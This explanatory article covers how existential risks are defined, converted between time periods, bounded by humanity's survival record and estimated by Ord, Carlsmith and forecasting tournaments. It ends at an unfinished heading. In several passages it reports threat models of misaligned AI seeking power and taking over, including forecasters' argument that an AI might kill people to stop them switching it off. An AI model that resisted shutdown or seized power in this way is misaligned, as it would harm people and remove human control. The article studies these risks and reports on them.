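# Adding up existential risks, and whether the total can be brought below 1 percent per century

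## What total existential risk is and what 1 percent per century means

Existential risk is the chance of an event that would permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential. The usual candidates are asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and misaligned artificial intelligence, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Researchers normally estimate these threats one at a time. Some then give a single figure for all of them together over the coming century, called the total existential risk. Estimates differ widely, and researchers disagree about whether the total is below 1 percent per century and, if it is not, whether people could reduce it below that level.

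### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe can be extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a bad regime that never ends. Extinction risk, the probability that no humans survive, covers only the first of these. Total existential risk is the probability that at least one existential catastrophe, from any cause, happens within a stated period. Global catastrophic risk is a looser term that covers any disaster that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide, including many that humanity would survive.

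Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds three problems with the simple definition of existential catastrophe as human extinction. First, humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so what matters is premature extinction. Second, *Homo sapiens* might evolve into a different species, which need not be a loss. The third and largest problem is that some outcomes would be about as bad as extinction but leave people alive. Greaves gives three examples: a nuclear war or pandemic that permanently reduces the survivors to subsistence, a totalitarian government that takes permanent control of the world, and climate change so severe that Earth can never again support more than a fraction of its present population.

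Suppose such a government takes power, rules for thousands of years and ends only when a supervolcano kills everyone. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, use this case to show a flaw in defining existential catastrophe only as extinction. Under that definition, the catastrophe happens at the eruption, even though the regime had done most of the damage long before.

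The same gap appears in forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, argues that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill a large fraction of people but probably not all of them. If a forecaster puts the chance of a permanent takeover this century at 4 percent, thinks it would lead to extinction one time in four, and sees no other existential risks, then their estimate is 1 percent for extinction but 4 percent for total existential risk. A forecast of premature extinction is therefore a lower bound on the total, which may be much higher.

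Writers do not always distinguish extinction risk from existential risk. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "P(doom)", AI researchers' shorthand for their guess at the chance of disaster from AI, means literal extinction to some of them and something wider to others. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) distinguishes the two ideas but then uses the terms interchangeably, because his review concerns extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise people to say "extinction risk" whenever they mean it, and *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* repeats the advice.

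The word "permanently" is hard to apply when recovery is possible but unlikely. Suppose a world government takes over and humanity has a slight chance of escaping it. If people do escape, the loss was not permanent, yet it would be odd to say beforehand that the takeover was nothing to fear. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of *expected* value, the average over possible futures weighted by how likely each one is. On their definition the takeover counts as a catastrophe at once, and if the hope of escape later disappears, that is a second catastrophe. Greaves also leans towards a definition based on expected value, though she thinks one based on actual outcomes is reasonable too. The drawback of using actual outcomes is that nobody living just after a takeover could be certain whether a catastrophe had happened.

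The choice of definition usually changes the total only slightly. Suppose a takeover has a 5 percent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 10 percent chance of later being reversed. It adds 4.5 percent to the total if only permanent losses count, and 5 percent under the expected-value definition.

### Why people want one number

A single total lets people compare causes that otherwise have little in common. *Total existential risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a website of the effective altruism movement, argues that permanent collapse may be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but both are so much worse than a future in which humanity fulfils its potential that the difference between them hardly matters. If so, existential risks can be compared by probability alone. A percentage point of risk from a pandemic then matters as much as a percentage point from AI, and money or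 effort should go wherever it reduces the total most.

The entry allows two exceptions. A catastrophe that led to a future full of suffering would be far worse than one that left the future empty. A technology can also raise both the risk and what humanity stands to gain, as AI might, and its share of the total risk then makes it look worse than it is. The assumption of equal severity also depends on ethics. Greaves notes that early extinction is not an enormous loss on some views about future people, or on some views that give great priority to preventing suffering.

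People may also want a total because they can't judge every risk themselves. In *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* (x-risk is short for existential risk), a forum writer describes wanting a trustworthy figure to defer to, especially on subjects the writer barely knows, such as synthetic biology and nuclear winter, and not finding one.

Economists have for decades used a similar number to give less weight to benefits far in the future, because nobody may be around to enjoy them. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, set the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, a benefit due in a hundred years counts for about 90 percent as much as the same benefit today. Stern's rate often appears in lists of extinction estimates, though it does not quite belong there. Michael Aird left it out of the database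 of published estimates he compiled in 2020, saying it "was not actually meant as an estimate".

### Converting between years, centuries and other periods

Estimates come per year, per century, "by 2100" or over five hundred years, and nobody can compare them until they share a unit. If the risk in each year is r and stays the same, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − r)^T. The risk over the whole period is whatever remains:

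risk over T years = 1 − (1 − r)^T

Running the formula backwards gives the annual rate that a longer-term estimate implies:

r = 1 − (1 − risk over T years)^(1/T)

A risk of 1 percent per century is about 0.01 percent a year, or one in ten thousand. Dividing by a hundred gives almost exactly the right answer here because the risk is small. Dividing or multiplying by a hundred is less accurate at higher rates, because each year's risk applies only if no existential catastrophe has already happened. Stern's 0.1 percent a year comes to about 9.5 percent a century rather than 10. An annual risk of 0.35 percent, the midpoint of one range in Aird's database, comes to about 30 percent a century rather than 35.

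The same method converts an estimate from one time horizon to another. Aird takes the philosopher William MacAskill's figure of 1 percent for the 21st century, treats it as covering the 80 years that were left when MacAskill gave it, and arrives at 1.25 percent per century. John Leslie's 30 percent over five centuries becomes 6.9 percent per century. Questions about the risk up to 2100 need particular care because the period they cover shrinks every year. An answer of 1 percent given at the end of 2026, with 73 years left, is equivalent to nearly 1.4 percent per century. Adjustments of this size can determine whether an estimate is above or below 1 percent per century.

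### What a risk of 1 percent buys

The table shows the effect of four constant rates of risk over time. "Lasting" means avoiding every kind of existential catastrophe, and the median is the time at which the chance of having lasted falls to one half.

| Risk per century | Risk per year | Risk over an 80-year life | Chance of lasting 10 centuries | Chance of lasting 100 centuries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
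| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.08% | 99% | 90% | 693 centuries |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.8% | 90% | 37% | 69 centuries |
| 9.5% (Stern's rate) | 0.1% | 7.7% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 | 6.9 centuries |
| 16.7% (one in six) | 0.18% | 14% | 16% | about 1 in 80 million | 3.8 centuries |

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the existential risk over the coming century at one in six. At that rate per century, humanity's median survival time is 3.8 centuries, about as long as from the 1640s to today. At 1 percent it is 69 centuries, longer than all of recorded history. Over a single century the two rates might feel alike, since humanity would probably survive under either. Over a hundred centuries, humanity has a fair chance of survival at 1 percent and practically none at one in six. Ord draws the same contrast in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He says that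 a period as dangerous as he thinks the present is can last only a handful of centuries before humanity either fails or lowers the risk, whereas someone who puts the risk at 1 percent could expect such a period to last a very long time.

These figures all assume a constant rate of risk, which is convenient but often wrong. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay replying to the philosopher David Thorstad, considers what Stern's rate implies over longer periods, which is a 99.3 percent chance of extinction within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. The essay accepts the rate as plausible for one century but rejects the long-run results as much too bleak. Some dangers, such as asteroids and nuclear arsenals, recur for as long as people are exposed to them, but others come from a transition that humanity goes through only once. For example, if people survive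 the arrival of AI more intelligent than themselves, much of that danger may be over. A suspected danger may also turn out not to exist, in which case the chance that it causes extinction does not grow with time.

Uncertainty about the annual rate has a large effect on the estimated chance of long-term survival. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high, which would put the true rate at or below 0.01 percent a year, or about 1 percent per century. Suppose Stern's rate and one ten times lower are equally likely to be right. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is 1 in 22,000 at Stern's rate and 37 percent at the lower one, for an average of about 18 percent. Averaging the two *rates* and then compounding would give only 0.4 percent. Over long periods the lower rate largely determines the average chance of survival, because nearly all the futures in which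 anyone is still alive are ones where the lower rate was the true one.

The timing of the risk within a century also matters. Aird's conversion of 1 percent to 1.25 percent holds only if the 20 extra years are, on average, as dangerous as the first 80. If nearly all the danger lies in the next few decades, the figure for the full century stays close to 1 percent.

### Three questions about the threshold

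The 1 percent threshold raises three questions: whether the total risk for the coming century is already below it on humanity's current course, whether people could bring the total below it, and whether they could keep it there. How much people would have to do to bring it below 1 percent depends on where they start. From one in six, the total would have to fall almost seventeenfold. Keeping it there is a separate question because a single safer century would greatly benefit the people alive in it but barely improve humanity's long-run chances. Suppose humanity cuts the risk from one in six to 1 percent for one century, after which it returns to one in six and stays there. The chance of lasting ten centuries rises from 16 percent to 19 percent, and the chance of lasting a hundred rises from about 1 in 83 million to about 1 in 70 million.

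The 1 percent threshold is a round number, useful mainly because serious estimates fall on both sides of it. Nothing in the theory singles it out. Each tenfold cut in a small constant risk makes the median time to catastrophe about ten times longer, and the table shows no point where danger turns into safety. A 1 percent risk is also not small by the standards people apply to other hazards. If the catastrophe were extinction, a 1 percent chance of it would mean about 80 million expected deaths, counting only a population of today's size.

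Published figures for this century differ by more than a hundredfold, partly because they measure different things. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a forecast of 0.3 percent for human extinction before 2100 from the prediction website Metaculus, and gives its own estimate of 50 percent for existential catastrophe from AI alone. MacAskill's figure is 1 percent, and Ord's is one in six. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports a 2022 tournament in which the median forecast of extinction by 2100 was 1 percent among superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting contests, and 6 percent among subject experts. ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes a figure of 19 percent for extinction from a 2008 survey of specialists.

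## Bounding the risks from how long humanity has survived

Natural extinction risk is the chance that something humans did not create, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, kills everyone. Researchers can put an upper limit on this part of the total without listing the possible causes, because *Homo sapiens* has survived natural hazards for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. A species facing a high risk per century would be very unlikely to last that long.

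Adding up known hazards one by one would miss those not yet discovered. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that scientists discovered many of the known hazards only in the last hundred years, and that he sees no particular sign that these discoveries are coming to an end. Humanity's long survival is evidence against a high risk from undiscovered hazards too, because people were exposed to them all along.

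### From 2,000 centuries to an upper limit

Suppose natural extinction risk had always been 1 percent per century. The chance of getting through 2,000 centuries in a row would then be

0.99^2000 ≈ 0.000000002

or about 2 in a billion. Either humanity has been extraordinarily lucky or the risk is lower than 1 percent.

To turn this into a limit on the risk, we choose the lowest probability of surviving this long that we would still find believable, then solve for the risk that gives that probability. With a cut-off of one in a thousand, (1 − r)^2000 = 0.001, so r is 0.34 percent per century. This is an upper limit at 99.9 percent confidence. *The case for reducing existential risks*, an article from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives roughly the same limit, 1 in 300. A cut-off of one in ten lowers the limit to 0.12 percent, and a cut-off of one in a million raises it to 0.69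 percent.

"Confidence" here describes how surprising humanity's survival would be at a given rate, not the probability that the true rate is lower, which also depends on prior beliefs. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, notes that someone who strongly favoured high rates at the start could still end up believing in one above the limit. But even to end up undecided between 1 percent per century and practically zero, that person would have needed starting odds of about 500 million to one in favour of 1 percent.

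A limit also differs from a best guess. In *How can we save the world?* (2021), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, Ord put natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.01 percent, and noted that species typically last about 10,000 centuries. Supervolcanoes account for nearly all of his figure. He put the risk from asteroids and comets at 1 in a million.

### Fossils, other species and volcanoes

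In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) modelled the chance of surviving t years at an annual extinction rate μ as e^(−μt), the continuous form of the compounding formula. They then calculated the rates at which humanity's survival would be 10, 100 or a million times less likely than at a negligible rate of one in 100 million a year. The table shows these limits, converted to risk per century, for different starting dates of humanity.

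| Start of the record | Years | 10 times less likely | 100 times less likely | A million times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 0.12% | 0.23% | 0.69% |
| Older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.44% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 0.04% | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.07% |

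Every figure is below 1 percent, including the one that combines the shortest record with the strictest test. The limits also hold if the rate varied, in which case they apply to its average over the whole period. Today's natural risk could be above that average, but Ord thinks it has probably fallen. People lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of the 200,000 years, but they now live on many continents and eat many different crops. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all those environments.

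Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors checked their limits against extinction rates for other species. The highest fossil-based rate they cite for mammals is about 0.02 percent per century. For hominins (humans and their extinct relatives), the median species lifespan is about 970,000 years when corrected for gaps in the fossil record, which implies a rate of 0.01 percent per century. Mass extinctions are rarer still, at about one every 30 million years even on a generous count of 18 in the past 541 million years.

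Only large volcanic eruptions came close to the limits. Eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen once every 17,000 years, according to a 2018 estimate, or about 0.6 percent per century. But at that rate, humans have already lived through about a dozen. The largest eruption of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

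These limits apply to extinction, not permanent collapse, and for most of the 2,000 centuries there was no civilisation to lose. Farming is only about 12,000 years old, and a record of that length can rule out only risks above 1.9 percent per century, even with the lax one-in-ten cut-off. The volcanic record is more useful. If every eruption in the 2018 estimate destroyed civilisation permanently, which is far too pessimistic, the risk would be 0.6 percent per century. Kilometre-wide asteroids, which hit Earth about once in 500,000 years, would add 0.02 percent. An undiscovered hazard that ended civilisations but spared the species would have to occur about every 25,000 years to bring even this pessimistic sum to 1 percent. Geologists would probably have found traces of something so frequent.

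### Whether survivors can learn from their own survival

Nobody can look back on a history that ended in extinction. If a thousand planets each had a human species and catastrophes wiped out 999 of them, the people on the last planet would still see that their own species had always survived, and might wrongly conclude that they had never been in much danger.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) tried to measure this effect in *Anthropic Shadow*, named for the part of possible history that no observer could find in the past. In their example, a supereruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given million years, and humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving it. The chance of no eruption is then 0.5, and the chance of an eruption that people survive is 0.05. Survivors will therefore find an eruption in their past in 0.05 out of 0.55 cases, or one in 11, and would underestimate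 the true chance of one in two by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the event, the larger the error, and for events that would certainly kill everyone, they conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors answer that observers must have survived for some time, but not necessarily for 200,000 years. Suppose species like ours typically died out after 1,000 years, and the step that made science possible took a million years on average. Very few would ever develop science, and those that did would mostly do so within the first thousand years or so, because the slower ones would have died out. A record of 200,000 years would still be very unlikely. When they modelled science as a single chance step, correcting for the fact that only survivors can observe their record raised their loosest upper limit from 0.69 percent per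 century to at most 0.83 percent, however slowly science tended to arise.

Their reply fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, because then no survivor could have a shorter record. They find this implausible. Anyone defending a risk of 1 percent per century must accept that humanity had only about a 2 in a billion chance of surviving this long, and that an early start to science was even less likely. The timing was also hardly fixed, since people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

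Thomas argues that no correction is needed. He imagines a Martian, Jill, whose existence never depended on what happened on Earth. She studies Earth's past, finds that humans have lasted 200,000 years, and reasonably concludes that their extinction rate is low. A human scientist has the same evidence, except that Jill knows "I am the Martian" and the human knows "I am the human". Thomas sees no reason why that difference should affect anyone's estimate of the danger.

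On his account, the factor of 5.5 is correct arithmetic that leaves out half the evidence. People who know the true chance of an eruption should expect to find fewer eruptions than that in their own past. But people who don't know the chance also learn something from having survived so long, namely that dangerous eruptions are probably rare. The two effects cancel, and the frequency in the historical record is a fair guide after all. He finds the same omission in the models by Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors, which take it for granted that humans reached science and so ignore what reaching it implies about the risk. With all the evidence included, the likelihood of a rate μ is

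(chance that science arises within 200,000 years, given survival) × e^(−μt)

The part in brackets does not depend on μ, so it does not affect the comparison between rates. The original limits still hold even if science always takes 200,000 years.

An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also concluded that the simple estimate is probably sound, though its writer worried about missing something that many clever people had seen. The underlying dispute is about how to reason from the fact of one's own existence, and Thomas concedes that his position is contentious. Ord told Wiblin and Koehler that some theories of such reasoning would create problems for parts of his book if true. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) proposes a method for estimating how common life is in the universe that, like Thomas's, uses all the evidence a person has.

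The dispute matters less for natural extinction than it might seem, because the comparisons with other species hardly depend on it. People would still be here to estimate the risk if *Homo erectus* had lasted only half of its 1.7 million years.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence free of survivor bias. They reasoned that if catastrophes often sterilised whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Because Earth formed late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, they derived an upper limit of one sterilising event per billion years. The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005). Kent argued that if catastrophes destroy planets at a constant rate after they form, a late planet is as likely as an early one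 to last long enough for observers to evolve, so its formation date is no evidence about the rate. The argument still works for something that would also stop planets from forming, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. In an extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and others for spotting loopholes and use Earth's formation date only for that case.

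### The record since 1945

Humans have had nuclear weapons for only 81 years, so the same method gives a very weak result for that period. If the total risk since 1945 had been 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving until now would have been 0.99^0.81, or 99.2 percent. At one in six per century, it would have been (5/6)^0.81, or 86.3 percent. The ratio of these chances is about 1.15, so someone who thought in 1945 that the two rates were equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 53 percent.

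With the one-in-ten cut-off, 2,000 centuries of survival put an upper bound of 0.12 percent per century on natural risk, while the 81 years since 1945 only bound human-made risk at 94 percent per century. Humanity would have to live with its dangerous technologies for about 23,000 years before survival alone lowered the second bound to 1 percent. Whether to correct for survivorship bias hardly matters for human-made risk, because 81 years of survival is so little evidence.

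Even 81 years overstates the track record for advanced AI and the tools for engineering pathogens, which are much newer than the bomb. A constant rate is also hard to defend for technologies that keep spreading. Ord says that if a hundred times as many people gain the ability to do something terrible, the behaviour of the few who had it before is a poor guide to what the rest will do.

The much longer record of surviving natural hazards helps only a little in bounding human-made risk. Humans may have survived because they are resilient, in which case they may also be harder to wipe out by other means. But they may instead have survived because the worst natural events are rare, which would not protect them from a new weapon. People lived through large natural changes in climate, but those ranged from roughly today's temperatures to colder ones, not hotter.

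Humanity's long survival only partly bounds the risk from natural pandemics, because conditions have changed. Before ships crossed the Atlantic, no single outbreak could reach everyone, whereas an infected traveller can now get almost anywhere in about a day. Medicine has also improved, and Ord is unsure how the changes balance out, so he does not count pandemics as a natural risk. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors use the survival record to calculate that modern conditions must have multiplied the danger from natural disease by at least 14 for it to carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction each year.

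### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace's rule of succession is forecasters' standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Under the rule, an event that has occurred S times in T trials has a chance of (S + 1)/(T + 2) of occurring in the next trial. The rule comes from treating every possible chance per trial, from 0 to 1, as equally likely at the start and then updating on the results.

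The difficulty is deciding what counts as a trial. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. The chance of another decade without earthquakes is 2/3 if the decade counts as one trial, but 11/21, or 52 percent, if each year does. Similarly, treating the 81 years since 1945 as one trial gives a one-in-three chance of existential catastrophe in the next 81 years, while treating each year as a trial gives about one in two.

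The answers differ because the starting assumptions differ. With yearly trials, Laplace's rule starts with even odds of catastrophe in the first year and only a 1 in 82 chance of getting through all 81 years. Nobody in 1945 had reason to believe the odds were that bad. The forum post *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* says the rule usually overestimates the probability of unprecedented events because it assumes even odds in the first trial.

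Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence on units of time. After T years without the event, their formula puts the chance of avoiding it for t more years at 1/(1 + t/T). The result still depends heavily on the starting date. For the next hundred years, the formula gives a 55 percent risk if the record starts in 1945, 0.8 percent if it starts with farming and 0.05 percent if it starts with *Homo sapiens*. The longest record is the right one for natural extinction. A 1945 start is reasonable for human-made risk, but Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula is a poor guide when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

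The forum post's remedy is to choose a lower probability for the first trial, based on similar events or common sense. If the chance of catastrophe in the first year is set at 1 in 1,000, the risk over a century is 9.1 percent before any evidence and 8.5 percent after 81 years of survival, so the result depends almost entirely on the starting probability.

### Near misses

Close calls might seem a richer source of evidence than the catastrophe itself, which has never happened. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. Only one of them, the Second World War, did.

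Counting such incidents barely changes the estimated risk of nuclear war. By Laplace's rule, 59 incidents without a nuclear war imply a 1 in 61 chance that the next one leads to war. At 59 incidents in 73 years, that comes to about 1.3 percent a year. Under a stricter standard that counted only 20 of them, the chance per incident would rise to 1 in 22, but there would be fewer incidents, and the annual risk would be 1.2 percent. Ignoring the incidents and applying the rule to 73 years without nuclear war gives 1.3 percent again. The estimates are close because a longer list raises the number of incidents per year but lowers the estimated chance that each one leads to war.

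The useful information is how close each incident came to nuclear war, and experts disagree about that. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American forces dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine armed with a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its commander ordered the torpedo readied and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch, but by others the submarine never came close to firing. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett cite one study for the view that many incidents nearly led to nuclear war and another for the view that none has since 1945. The three decline to estimate a probability because it would take too much guesswork.

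Such judgements can matter far more than the fact that humanity has survived. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, his lower figure implies an extinction risk for 1962 of about 1 in 3,000, more than four times the loosest annual limit on natural risk. But this estimate depends on Kennedy's judgement and an assumed chance of extinction, neither of which comes from the survival record.

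Natural causes alone are too small a risk to push the total above 1 percent per century. Ord's best guess for them is a hundredth of 1 percent, and even the loosest upper limit on natural extinction risk is just over two-thirds of 1 percent. If the total is above 1 percent, human-made risk is the reason, and we cannot tell from 81 years of survival how large that risk is.

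## Estimating each human-made risk from expert judgement and forecasts

Humanity's record of surviving human-made risks is too short to determine how large they are, so estimates rely largely on judgement. Some people state a figure of their own. Others split a risk into steps and multiply the probabilities, or pool many people's estimates into a single number.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in a review of the ways researchers estimate the chance of existential catastrophes, compared these approaches with others such as computer models and prediction markets. They assessed how rigorous each one is, how well it handles uncertainty, whether researchers with little money can use it, and how much the results help with policy. No method was best overall. A personal estimate is quick and easy to explain, but nobody else can check it. A survey draws on more people, though the result depends on who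 replies. Beard and his co-authors were more troubled that researchers often repeat numbers from poor applications of a method when better ones are available.

Splitting a risk into steps at least lets readers see where they disagree. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which looks ahead to 2070. He gave a 65 percent chance that people can affordably build AI systems able to plan and act strategically, and an 80 percent chance that they have strong incentives to do so. He gave a 40 percent chance that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and a 65 percent chance that some of the unsafe ones seek power in ways that cause enormous damage. These four multiply to about 14 percent, as Rose Hadshar notes in a summary of AI forecasts. Carlsmith then multiplied by a 40 percent chance that the AI systems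 go on to disempower all of humanity and a 95 percent chance that this would be an existential catastrophe, which gives about 5 percent.

Small errors build up in a calculation like this. Lowering all six numbers by a tenth nearly halves the answer, to 2.7 percent. Someone certain that such systems will be possible by 2070 would get 7.9 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

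### Toby Ord's table

The best-known full set of estimates is in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). The estimates cover all existential catastrophes, not only extinction, over the hundred years to 2120.

| Cause | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
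| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
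| **All human-made risks** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** |

Ord explained his estimate of the risk from AI to Wiblin and colleagues. He thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century and, if that happens, a 20 percent chance that humanity loses control of its future. Multiplying the two gives 10 percent.

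He asks readers not to take the numbers as objective or precise. "Their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude," he writes, and any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if his estimates are three times too high, the risk is still 3.3 percent from AI and 1.1 percent from engineered pandemics, so either alone would keep the total above 1 percent.

Critics object that Ord's table is one man's opinion. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that many people cite these figures even though Ord is not a specialist in every field they cover. The defence of giving numbers is that vague words are worse. Rodriguez points out that someone who calls the risk from AI "high" might mean 2 percent or 40 percent, and nobody can argue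 with the claim until they know which.

Aird raises a related worry in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*: readers might anchor on the numbers, keeping their own guesses too close to the first figure they saw. His database of published estimates helps, because readers can compare Ord's figure for a risk with other people's. But people who publish an estimate of the chance of extinction are probably more worried about it than people who don't, so an average of the whole database would tend to be too high.

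Other critics dispute particular estimates. James Fodor, who wrote a critical review of the book, put the risk from AI over the same hundred years at 0.0005 percent, according to Hadshar's summary. Ord's figure is 20,000 times higher, a gap too large to explain by treating both as order-of-magnitude estimates.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reassessed four of the biggest risks about five years after finishing *The Precipice*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because extreme warming looked less likely, and that the risk from nuclear war had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine. For pandemics and AI he described changes in both directions, and he did not publish a new table of estimates.

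### From a conference survey to a tournament

Before Ord's book, the most quoted estimate was a 19 percent chance of human extinction by 2100. This was the median answer in an informal survey that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom carried out in 2008 at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. For individual causes, the medians were 5 percent for superintelligent AI, 5 percent for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 2 percent for an engineered pandemic and 1 percent for nuclear war. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, and they had nothing to gain by being accurate. Most recent lists leave out nanotechnology or rank it far lower, which shows how quickly expert concern can shift.

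The Forecasting Research Institute tried to do better with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its staff spent about six months defining the questions so that everyone would forecast the same events. "Extinction" meant the world's population falling below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant more than 10 percent of humanity dying within five years.

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, whom the institute chose from about 500 applicants. Most of the experts studied AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or climate change at universities, think tanks or companies. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 percent of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, and worry about extinction is more common in that movement than elsewhere.

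Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts and revised their answers. Next the organisers mixed the two groups, and finally each team read what other teams had concluded. At every stage people had to explain their forecasts, and together they wrote more than 5 million words. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

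Accuracy was harder to reward, since nobody can collect a bonus for correctly forecasting extinction. For questions about the near future, the institute set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted the superforecasters' and experts' answers and earned more the closer they came. Karger and his colleagues had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public. Those paid to match superforecasters' answers did about as well as those paid for being right, and both groups did better than those paid for neither. But Karger says the tournament's main results are participants' own beliefs, which were not rewarded.

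The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. "Specialists" are experts in the relevant field, except in the last row, which covers all the experts.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Causes humans did not create, except disease | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.004% |
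| All causes, as a separate question | 9% | 1% | 6% |

The experts gave higher numbers than the superforecasters mainly for human-made risks. The two groups almost agreed about asteroids and other natural hazards.

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, yet they thought AI was five times as likely to kill everyone. Dividing their extinction estimates by their catastrophe estimates suggests that a catastrophe caused by AI would end in extinction about one time in six, compared with one in 54 for nuclear weapons and one in 150 for a pathogen. Most disasters leave survivors in remote places, whereas an AI system with its own aims might go after them.

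Sceptical teams argued that an AI would gain little from hunting down millions of scattered people, and that humans would fight back. Others replied that the AI might use up resources people need to live, or kill people to stop them from switching it off.

Specialists put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 8 percent, twice the superforecasters' figure, but their figure for extinction from nuclear weapons was more than seven times the superforecasters'. Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* suggests that the two groups disagreed less about the chance of war than about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a nuclear winter. Others doubted that even a global war would, and pointed out that most of the fighting would be outside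 the Southern Hemisphere.

For natural disease, forecasters at least had a historical rate to start from. Bridget Williams, who summarised the biological forecasts with the institute, reports that teams most often put this rate, the annual chance of an outbreak that kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years, at 0.3 to 0.35 percent. At that rate, the chance of such an outbreak by 2100 is more than 20 percent. Most forecasters gave lower estimates because of vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance. For engineered pathogens, they disagreed about how hard it is to make something both deadly and contagious, and about why a government would want a weapon it could not aim.

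Participants answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens privately, outside the main tournament, because the organisers didn't want people to discuss in writing how to cause such an outbreak. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, so the specialists' 1.01 percent is the view of a very small group.

### Why the forecasters did not agree

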